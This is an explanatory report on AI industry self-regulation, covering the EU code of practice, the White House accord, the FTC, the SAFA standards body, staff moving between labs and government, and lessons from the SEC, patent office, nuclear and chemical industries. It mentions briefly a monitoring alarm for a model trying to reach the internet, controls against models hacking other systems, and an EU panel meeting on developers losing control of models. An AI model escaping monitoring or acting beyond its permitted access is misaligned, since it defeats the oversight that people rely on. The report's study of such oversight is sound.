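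The Commission said the chairs needed to hear from model providers in detail because those companies have to apply the code. It also promised to give the other participants minutes of the workshops. The Commission's reason for holding the workshops is sound, since a chair who wants to know whether a test is feasible has to ask someone who runs such tests. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a civil rights group that reads in the minutes what the companies asked for still doesn't get time with the chairs to argue against it.

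It is harder to say whether the access changed the code. Critics pointed to the third draft, which moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that companies must assess to a list of risks for them to consider. The drafts do not give a reason for the move. Industry had wanted a shorter list, so lobbying may have influenced it. The chairs may also have decided that other laws already deal with discrimination, or that the code should concentrate on the most catastrophic risks.

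The companies evidently didn't get everything they wanted, because Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, along with some smaller companies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

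The Act matters most when a company breaks its commitments. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The fine is for breaking the Act rather than the code, so Meta can be fined too.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that other executives came to the meeting but didn't sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos. Of the six companies that signed, all but Nvidia and xAI belong to the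 Frontier Model Forum, as do Microsoft and Amazon.

The commitments fit on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company is to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
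2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Suppose a lab's monitoring software, which belongs to the first layer, is meant to raise an alarm whenever a model in training tries to reach the internet. The internal team would test whether the alarm goes off, and the auditor would test it independently. If both found that it failed one time in ten, the board committee would hear about it even if the managers in charge preferred to carry on.

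The legal publisher National Law Review points out that banks and many other companies already work this way, on the principle that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls. Some labs also have parts of it. For example, OpenAI could probably present its existing Safety and Security Committee as the fourth layer.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices" for safety. This promise could matter more than the four layers, because controls can't be checked until someone decides what a good one is, and the same companies would decide that.

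The accord has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. The signatories didn't name any auditors, set qualifications for them or define "independent". They didn't specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds something serious, or promise to publish the audits. The September text had no deadlines. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text does say that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

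### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company makes it in public. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which may include telling customers that a company does something when it doesn't. The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even when those policies promised more than the law required. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the FTC could also punish a lab that doesn't live up to the accord, because the six companies made their commitments publicly.

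The accord's wording gives this argument some support. The signatories wrote that each company should develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", so they could hardly claim that the promises weren't meant for customers. Some of the promises are also specific enough to check, and it would be easy to make a case against a company that told the public it had an outside auditor when it had none.

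Most cases would be harder. The companies promised "robust" controls, and the Cato Institute itself asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are robust. A lab with weak controls could say it had considered them robust, and the FTC would have to show that the lab's promise misled people. The FTC would also have to find out about the failure, which would depend on an investigation, a leak or an accident if labs had no duty to publish audits.

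Deception law also can't make a company promise anything. A new lab that never signed the accord has made no promise the FTC could enforce, and a signatory that openly withdrew probably wouldn't face deception claims over its later conduct. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might treat the four layers as the industry's standard of care, so that a company without them would look negligent after an accident, but that could take years of lawsuits.

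Even if the FTC wins a case, it usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can then seek fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook, for example, settled an FTC privacy case in 2012 and, seven years later, paid $5 billion for violating that settlement.

Finally, someone has to be willing to bring the case. The president who signed the accord prefers self-policing, and his administration may not want to sue the companies that signed it with him. The Cato Institute also worries that, because nobody has defined what the government may do if a company falls short, officials could punish a lab they dislike with little justification, for instance through export controls. With terms this vague, a lab's treatment could depend on its relationship with the administration.

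### What followed the accord

Several signatories were already planning a body that could write the standards. Five days before the signing, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies wanted to launch a standards organisation without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

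The comparison with FINRA is generous to SAFA, because FINRA has a government agency above it and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. The labs had wanted federal oversight for SAFA too, but a draft executive order stalled inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's report, attributes this to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

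According to 李, SAFA would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation, but its membership rules were still undecided. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who might have to meet standards they had no part in writing. The possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, the OpenAI foundation director who also advises the government, though the organisers hadn't yet approached everyone on the list. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and no launch had been reported by early December.

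Any such body also risks breaking competition law, because rivals who agree on how they develop products may be forming a cartel. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that labs could coordinate on safety. According to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or using regulation to keep out new competitors. The FTC, which might enforce the accord's promises, is therefore wary of the promise to meet and set standards together.

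On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy. The Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) links it to keeping the US in the lead. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) adds that the Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

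In November ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They committed to permit some independent testing, to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta hadn't signed, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce this declaration either. When every pledge is optional, a company can choose the ones that suit it. Meta, for example, signed the White House accord but neither the Paris call nor the EU code.

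The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories (SpaceX, now xAI's parent, took xAI's place). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House announced. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they "will aim" for the board committee to have met to review compliance.

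These dates make it easier to check whether companies are following the accord. Oddly, though, the companies are to hire auditors by January, a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. The standards are internal, so each company may be free to write its own. The White House announced no penalty for missing the deadlines, as far as CNA's account shows.

### The four arrangements compared

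| Question | Frontier Model Forum | National AI Advisory Committee | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Companies with frontier models, a safety record and a three-year funding commitment | People whom the commerce secretary appoints | Nearly 1,000 participants in the drafting; model providers may sign | Six companies signed; no published rule for joining later |
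| Who pays? | Member companies, plus philanthropists for the safety fund | US government | European Commission for the process; companies for compliance | Each company for its own controls and auditor |
| Who drafts? | Forum and company staff, with some outside experts | Members, in working groups | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs | Not clear for the accord; the companies for later standards |
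| Who decides? | A board of six company employees | The full committee on its advice; the government on whether to act | The chairs on the text; the Commission and member states on approval | Each company, with its board committee |
| What is published? | Briefs and technical reports, but not the warnings that members share | Advice and records of full meetings | Three drafts and the final code | The accord and some dates; no duty to publish audits |
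| What happens to a company that ignores it? | No published penalty | Nothing, since the advice is for the government | It must show in another way that it obeys the AI Act, and risks a fine if it doesn't | No penalty in the text; possibly an FTC case for deception |

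## What happens when people move between AI labs and public policy?

Many of the people who draft safety codes, sit on advisory committees or test AI models for a government have worked for an AI lab or later do. People who move between the two bring knowledge that is hard to get any other way, but they may also keep friendships, shares or the hope of another job. Individual careers can show what a person knew and which ties they kept, but finding out whether such ties change how officials treat labs requires comparing many officials and many decisions. The best comparisons come from other industries.

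### What a policy adviser at a lab does

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a research scientist on its policy team, then as head of policy research and finally as senior adviser for "AGI readiness". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) He advised the company's executives and board. When he left in October 2024, he said the job involved asking whether OpenAI was ready to manage increasingly powerful AI and whether the rest of the world was ready, which included how governments should regulate OpenAI. He said neither was ready, and he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find that controversial.

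Besides giving advice, he ran teams that started OpenAI's external red teaming programme and led the work on its first several system cards, the reports a lab publishes about a model's tests and risks. In its deployment guidance, the Partnership on AI later recommended similar practices to every lab. An adviser can therefore influence norms across the industry without speaking to a government.

Brundage felt he couldn't publish freely while working at OpenAI. The company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he struggled to write about all the topics he thought important. He considered some restrictions reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's policy on them, but the restrictions had become too much for him. He also lacked time for research that he thought would have more effect if it came from outside the company.

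Brundage also faced a credibility problem. He believed that AI was improving very quickly and that governments needed to act sooner, but people often dismiss such claims as hype when they come from a company that sells AI. He thought people were right to question industry's policy ideas, given its financial interests, and wanted more "industry-independent voices" in the debate. He didn't conclude that everyone should leave AI labs, but he thought policy research benefits from being done outside them more often than technical safety and security work does.

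He expected to lose some information about the newest systems. In 2024 he judged that labs' internal systems were not far ahead of what the public could use, so the loss seemed modest. The loss is greater whenever labs hold back their strongest models.

His relationship with OpenAI continued after he left. The company offered his next project funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not review his work before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. He also thanked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for comments on a draft of the post explaining his departure, so one of the people he had been advising saw the explanation before the public did. He may have shared the draft simply as a courtesy.

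OpenAI then split up Brundage's team, moving the economists under its new chief economist and the others to various teams. There may have been good managerial reasons for this, but it shows that internal advisers have little organisational independence, since the company decides whether their jobs exist.

### An auditing institute and a European panel

In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of the leading labs. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) summarised the idea as not letting AI companies grade their own homework. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of whether a lab's safety claims are true and its practices meet relevant standards, done with secure access to non-public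 information. AVERI mainly does research and advocacy, but also plans some pilot audits with companies.

Knowing how a lab works helps people raise questions about audits that an outsider might not think to ask. One that AVERI wants to settle is whether auditors should use laptops issued by the lab, so that the lab's own security protects its secrets.

AVERI also has ties to the industry. According to The Decoder, it raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these are "non-executive employees and alums", that foundations and other donors also contribute, and that no donor supplies most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI credits to use their models. Brundage is much more independent than he was at OpenAI, because an employee who donates privately can't dismiss him or review his papers, but some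 of his organization's funding still comes from the industry.

Brundage now also advises a regulator. The European Commission's June press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), announced a scientific panel of 60 experts to help the Commission apply the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Brundage as a member. The panel can alert the EU's AI Office to systemic risks and advises it on classifying and evaluating models. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

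Members serve renewable two-year terms and declare their interests publicly. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, a member can't be employed by a model provider or have a contract with one during the term. This rules out advising OpenAI and the Commission at the same time, but people who used to work for a provider can join. Brundage joined less than two years after he left OpenAI, and the panel helps to enforce the law against the company. Excluding everyone who had worked at a lab would have made the panel look more independent, but it would have lost knowledge it probably needs.

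Brundage's other posts show how small this field is. CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage* lists him as an adviser to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and to the RAND Corporation, a think tank. José Hernández-Orallo, another member of the EU panel, and Gillian Hadfield, another former OpenAI adviser, both advise AVERI.

### Moves in each direction

Jade Leung led work on governance at OpenAI before moving to the UK government. OECD's *Jade Leung*, a profile from her time at the company, lists her as a member of an expert group on the future of AI, so she was contributing to public policy before she left. National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser* dates her time at OpenAI to 2021–2023. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, confirms in its description of its leadership that she is now its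 chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* describes a job that includes preparing the country for AI's effects and unlocking its benefits. Leung brought experience of how a lab makes decisions. She had also worked on testing, and GovAI's *Jade Leung* features a paper on how to evaluate models for extreme risks. GovAI, the research centre she helped to found, still lists her as an affiliate. Her other evident tie is through the institute, whose work includes testing models from companies like her former employer. Official biographies of this kind list posts rather than shareholdings, so readers can't tell from them whether someone also has a financial tie.

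In September 2026, Matt Clifford, her predecessor as the prime minister's adviser, stepped down as chair of a British government research agency and joined Anthropic, Financial News reported.

Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler moved from the Partnership on AI to OpenAI. Campbell had been the Partnership's head of safety-critical AI and worked on how researchers should publish findings that someone might misuse. Lancaster University's repository lists a Campbell, presumably her, as an author of the Partnership's 2021 white paper on the subject. She brought experience of negotiating voluntary practices to a company that had to apply them. According to a Foresight Institute speaker biography, she led a team of safety specialists at OpenAI working on the responsible use of language models, and still advised the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where she had been assistant director.

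Adler had been the Partnership's chief of staff. According to his MATS profile, *Steven Adler*, he then spent four years working on safety and governance at OpenAI, where at one point he led his team's tests of whether models had dangerous capabilities or could do AI research. The team published many of these tests, so people outside OpenAI could use them too. Adler is now an independent researcher, and his interests include how governments or groups of companies could hold every lab to a high standard. His profile lists no current post at OpenAI or the Partnership.

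These two moves differ from a regulator's because the Partnership can't punish a lab. Its staff therefore have little to offer a lab in exchange for a job. However, they influence how demanding the Partnership's advice is, and some of the companies that receive it may later hire them. Nothing suggests that Campbell or Adler softened anything in the hope of being hired.

Dean Ball moved to OpenAI from the White House, where he had worked on the AI Action Plan as a senior policy adviser. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, he said he would lead a new team, Strategic Futures, and help shape the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. OpenAI gained someone who knows how the administration makes AI policy and presumably still knows many of the people who make it. Ball often criticized the industry and the government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer,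 said it was good that the company wouldn't always agree with him.

Ball may also have remained a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, while at OpenAI. The source for this is Awesome Capital's *OpenAI taps Trump's former AI adviser* (2026), a blog's copy of a news report, which is weak evidence; confirmation from the think tank would be better. His OpenAI work would include proposals for legislation, so readers of his think-tank papers would want to know about both employers. AVERI also listed him as an adviser at its launch, about six months before he started at OpenAI.

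Ball left the White House shortly after the plan came out in the summer of 2025 and joined OpenAI nearly a year later. His later job doesn't show that he wrote the plan to please the company. Several people worked on it, and nobody knows what it would have contained if none of them had wanted to work for a lab.

### Do officials go easy on firms that may hire them?

The prospect of a job in industry could plausibly affect officials in two ways. Under the leniency hypothesis, officials go easy on firms that may hire them, or spend their time making friends instead of enforcing the rules. Under the skill hypothesis, they work harder, because a good record shows future employers what they can do. Which effect occurs depends on why firms hire former officials. Officials have a reason to be lenient if firms hire them for their contacts and as a reward for favours, but they have a reason to become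 very good at regulating if firms hire them for their expertise.

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes*, tested the two hypotheses on trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. Many of these lawyers later join private firms that defend companies against the SEC. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, an earlier manuscript of the study, describe how they traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts. When data collection ended in 2011, 196 of them were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms, and 37 had gone to other employers.

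The researchers couldn't measure toughness by wins because the SEC settled 93% of the cases, so they looked at how much the SEC collected in damages, whether it also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the company's chief executive personally. Charging a chief executive antagonises an influential person, so a lawyer looking for a job might avoid it.

On average, the lawyers who later joined law firms were no more lenient than the rest. They were associated with larger damages in cases that involved damages, and did not differ from the rest on the other two measures.

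The results were clearer when the researchers considered which firm had hired the lawyer. Firms with more use for SEC expertise tended to hire lawyers who had been tougher. The researchers scored each lawyer by the number of cases in the sample that the future employer had defended. Latham & Watkins had defended six, so a lawyer who went there scored six, while one who stayed at the SEC scored zero. For each additional point, damages were 28% higher on average, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and the SEC was 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive.

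That fits the skill hypothesis, but talented lawyers may get both better results and better job offers. The result held when deHaan and colleagues controlled for experience and for attending an Ivy League law school, and separately for each lawyer's likelihood of leaving, but these are rough measures of talent. If talent explains the pattern, the prospect of a job didn't make the lawyers tougher, although it may still have helped the SEC recruit good people.

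There were also some signs of leniency. Lawyers who left for specialist firms had weaker results on some measures if they had worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if the new firm already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts are probably most useful in those situations, so these exceptions are consistent with a minority of lawyers being hired for whom they knew.

The study has a large gap. The greatest favour a lawyer can do a firm is never to bring a case, and the SEC doesn't disclose which investigations it drops. deHaan and colleagues tried to get round this by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which would be hard to drop quietly, and found no difference in the results. They could not study rule-making or the SEC's senior leaders. Their averages also don't rule out individual scandals. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, has described several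 cases in which the revolving door appeared to weaken the SEC's oversight, including its oversight of the bank Bear Stearns.

The researchers also looked at movement in the other direction, in a smaller test of 195 lawyer-case pairings. They found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

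Tabakovic and Wollmann found much stronger evidence of leniency in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), a working paper that they revised in 2024 and that has not been formally peer reviewed. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Inventors usually apply through a law firm, whose name is at the top of the correspondence, and these firms like to hire former examiners.

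The data covered slightly over a million applications, of which examiners granted 63%. Examiners who later left for private-sector patent work had decided about 7% of the applications. The patent office assigns applications within each technical speciality roughly at random, so examiners could not pick easy ones from firms they liked. Tabakovic and Wollmann could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms, and how different examiners treated the same firm.

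Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. For an examiner who would normally approve 67 of 100 applications, this implies about 75 to 79 approvals for a future employer.

An examiner might favour a firm for another reason, such as a sincere belief that it does good work, and then apply for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore checked whether examiners were also generous to firms where they might have hoped to work but never did. They assumed that people care a lot about where they live, so they used location to identify these firms. Examiners granted roughly 6–11% more patents to firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. Examiners who later left for the private sector also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

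The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring, and weaker in recessions. The resulting patents also seem to have been worse. Other patents cited them 21–27% less often than expected, and they were broader, because the examiners had made applicants narrow their claims less. Together, these patterns are hard to explain without favouritism.

Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that anyone made a deal. An examiner who merely avoids annoying a possible employer would produce the same data. They also warn against concluding that the government should restrict examiners' later jobs. Restrictions might discourage talented people from joining, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder even if it biases them.

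The two studies measured different things, so they don't really contradict each other. deHaan and colleagues mainly asked whether lawyers who left for law firms were tough in general, whereas Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether examiners favoured particular firms. An official could work hard on most cases and still go easy on one company. Something like this seems to happen among credit rating analysts. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, a 2015 study by Kempf found that analysts gave modestly higher ratings to firms that later hired them, but were also more accurate overall.

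Other research doesn't settle the matter. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the evidence inconclusive on whether departures had weakened the SEC. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that whether the revolving door is desirable may depend on the agency. If so, the answer for an AI testing unit depends on which agency it resembles.

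### How far the results apply to AI

An official who tests AI models may leave for the company that built them, which has a direct interest in the results. In this respect AI officials are more like patent examiners, who may join law firms that want patents for their clients, than like SEC lawyers. An SEC lawyer typically leaves for a firm that defends accused companies, and that firm may admire a tough prosecutor.

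Another difference is that a patent examiner can choose among many law firms as future employers, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. A government testing unit may deal with all of them, so an official who wanted to be able to work for any of them might go easy on the whole industry. Tabakovic and Wollmann's method would not detect this, because it identifies favouritism by comparing one firm with another.

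Small agencies probably make the leniency problem worse. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which draws on interviews across government, industry and research, describes the US government's AI teams as typically small and overextended, with most of the country's AI security experts working elsewhere. Supervisors may therefore lack the time or knowledge to check an evaluator's judgement. Similarly, supervisors at the patent office had to approve junior examiners' decisions but mostly rubber-stamped them. However, outside researchers, rivals and journalists examine a major new AI model as soon as it is available, so an evaluator who overlooked an obvious danger would risk embarrassment, whereas a mistaken patent rarely makes the news.

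Money could also matter more. After two years, patent examiners earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while patent attorneys could start at as much as $160,000. Labs can offer shares on top of a salary, and those shares may become much more valuable if regulators are lenient. A former lab employee in government who still holds shares also benefits from leniency, even without planning to return. Neither study covers this. Lawyers who leave private firms for the SEC don't usually keep a stake in them, so the finding that these lawyers behaved normally is weak evidence that officials who still own part of a lab would do the same.

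Because skilled people are scarce, an official whose skills every lab wants will probably get offers anyway and has less need to please anyone. OpenAI hired Ball although he had criticised the industry, and it gave a board seat to Paul Christiano, who had run government tests of leading companies' models. Both men had useful expertise, which fits the skill hypothesis, but their appointments also fit the suspicion that labs recruit such people for their influence. But the shortage also makes it hard for a government to refuse people who have worked at a lab or may want to, because it has few others to choose from.

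The evidence is weakest for policy advisers. SEC lawyers and patent examiners decide individual cases, which researchers can count. Someone in Ball's or Leung's position helps decide what a government worries about, what it asks of companies and which laws it proposes. A favour to industry might be a proposal left out of a first draft, which would benefit every lab at once.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI officials. The closest is a count by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that wants future Democratic administrations to avoid hiring such people. In August 2026 it had identified 98 former senior Biden administration staff at AI companies, and it soon raised the number to more than 100, including 22 at OpenAI. The move is therefore common, but the project didn't compare what these people did in office with what their colleagues did. It also acknowledges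 that the Trump administration may have pushed some career officials out, and those people may not have been planning to leave.

A proper study would need many more decisions than AI agencies have made so far, and a record of who made each one. Court files name the SEC's lawyers, and the patent office names the examiner on every application. If an AI testing unit publishes its findings only under the unit's name, outsiders can't match an evaluator's judgements to the company that later hires that evaluator.

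## When does it work to let firms help write their own rules?

A government that lets AI labs help write the rules can draw on what whole companies know, rather than the one person's knowledge it gets by hiring a former lab employee, but it also has to deal with the companies' interests. The usual case for doing so is that firms know things regulators don't, industry practices can change faster than statutes, and firms are more likely to follow rules they helped write. These claims can all be true and still justify little, because each depends on a condition that may not hold.

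The easiest argument to accept for letting firms help is that they know more about AI's dangers than regulators do. Clark and Hadfield point out that much of this expertise is inside research labs, almost all of which belong to companies, while the people who design public regulation mostly trained in the humanities and social sciences. A lab can tell a regulator how long a safety test takes and how a dangerous model might pass it. But a regulator who can't check the answer depends on the lab, so somebody outside the firms needs enough skill and access to notice when an answer is wrong or self-serving.

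The claim about speed is also plausible. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025), which Dean Ball wrote before his time at the White House, gives an example. Many proposed and existing rules cover only models above some technical threshold. Several of these thresholds predate "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from a further stage of training, and would have missed some of the best ones. An industry committee could correct such a mistake in weeks, whereas a legislature might need years. But a committee can weaken a rule just as quickly, so speed is only an advantage if outsiders can see the changes and somebody can stop a bad one.

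Firms may follow rules they helped to write because the rules are practical. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes three other ways a voluntary scheme might work without formal penalties. Executives may be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, firms may adopt new values, and members may learn cheaper ways to do what the scheme requires. This depends on compliance costing less than pretending to comply. High compliance also proves little if the rules only describe what the firms were already doing.

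### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The US nuclear industry is the best-known success. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979, a panel appointed by President Carter recommended an industry safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The companies that ran nuclear plants formed and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

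INPO regularly inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other plants, who know where problems are usually found. The team assesses the plant against performance objectives that the industry helped to develop. INPO then gives the plant a numerical grade and follows up on the problems. A bad grade is hard for an executive to explain away to peers who run the same kind of plant. In a presentation on why INPO works, James Ellis, a former head of the institute, listed these grades together with debriefings for chief executives, tough language and pressure from the rest of the industry.

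Ellis also listed insurance rates, so a bad grade can cost an operator money. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the government regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He adds that the operators were in effect insuring one another. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every operator has to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant where it happened. A well-run company could therefore lose a lot of money because of a badly run one, and another serious accident could turn the public against every plant in the country. The title of the sociologist Joseph Rees's book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

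Operators that ignore INPO also risk action by a public regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a statutory duty to check that operators obey federal safety rules, and it can close a plant. INPO normally keeps its grades confidential, which makes it easier for plant staff to be frank with inspectors. But King and Lenox report that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

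Rees concluded that INPO was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. This is hard to prove because no group of similar US plants outside INPO existed for comparison, and the NRC was also changing its own rules after Three Mile Island. Confidential grades make independent checks harder still. Ellis knew the institute well but was not a neutral judge.

The regulator and the industry body have also become close. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined their relationship at the request of two members. In May 2026 the NRC published the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which describes American nuclear safety for other countries to review. Its title page lists the NRC and INPO as joint preparers. This is a sensible way to pool information, but it also means an industry body helps write the official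 account of how safe the industry is.

In 2010 the White House commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered suggesting a similar body for oil companies. Its co-chair, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the American industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

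The codes specified which activities companies had to carry out but not what results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to reduce its waste continually but could choose by how much, and King and Lenox note that using less paper in its offices would be enough. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so by the time of the study.

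King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database to which US factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these firms took part in Responsible Care, and in 1996, 160 did. Members were mostly large firms and owned about a third of the facilities.

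Some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, so the researchers weighted each by its toxicity, based on the smallest spill that companies must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. The researchers then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. This avoids blaming a company merely for being large or for making a product that is dirty to produce.

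Companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to be members. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, since dirty companies have the most to learn. But in the main analysis, members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Pollution from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully say they had become much cleaner. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before the programme existed.

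King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that Responsible Care did harm. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect, though this test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or may already have made the cheapest improvements. The researchers measured only emissions, although some of the codes dealt with accidents, transport and relations with local people. The safest conclusion is that they found no benefit in the programme's most measurable area.

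They suggest that membership could serve as a "smoke screen". If every member displays the same commitment, customers and campaigners can't easily tell a careful company from a careless one, so a careless company has a good reason to join and little reason to change. The programme might even have helped non-members to improve, by directing public attention at them.

The association reformed the programme, so the study's result applies to the early version. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the codes and that a new mandatory security programme required third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had played a direct role in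 improving Responsible Care.

### Why the results differed

The most obvious difference is the penalties. A badly run nuclear plant could face higher insurance costs and an order to close, while a chemical company that ignored the codes could expect its trade association to offer help. The association had limited room to be stricter, because competition law restricts how far rival companies can punish one another for breaking an agreement. That restriction doesn't apply to the NRC, which is a good reason to leave the heaviest penalties to a public body.

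An accident at one chemical company did hurt the others to some extent, since the public blamed the whole industry for Bhopal. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes more generally that a whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. But the harm to chemical companies was mainly to their shared reputation, which a trade association can protect by persuading people that the industry is safe. Nuclear operators also shared the cost of damages, which advertising wouldn't reduce.

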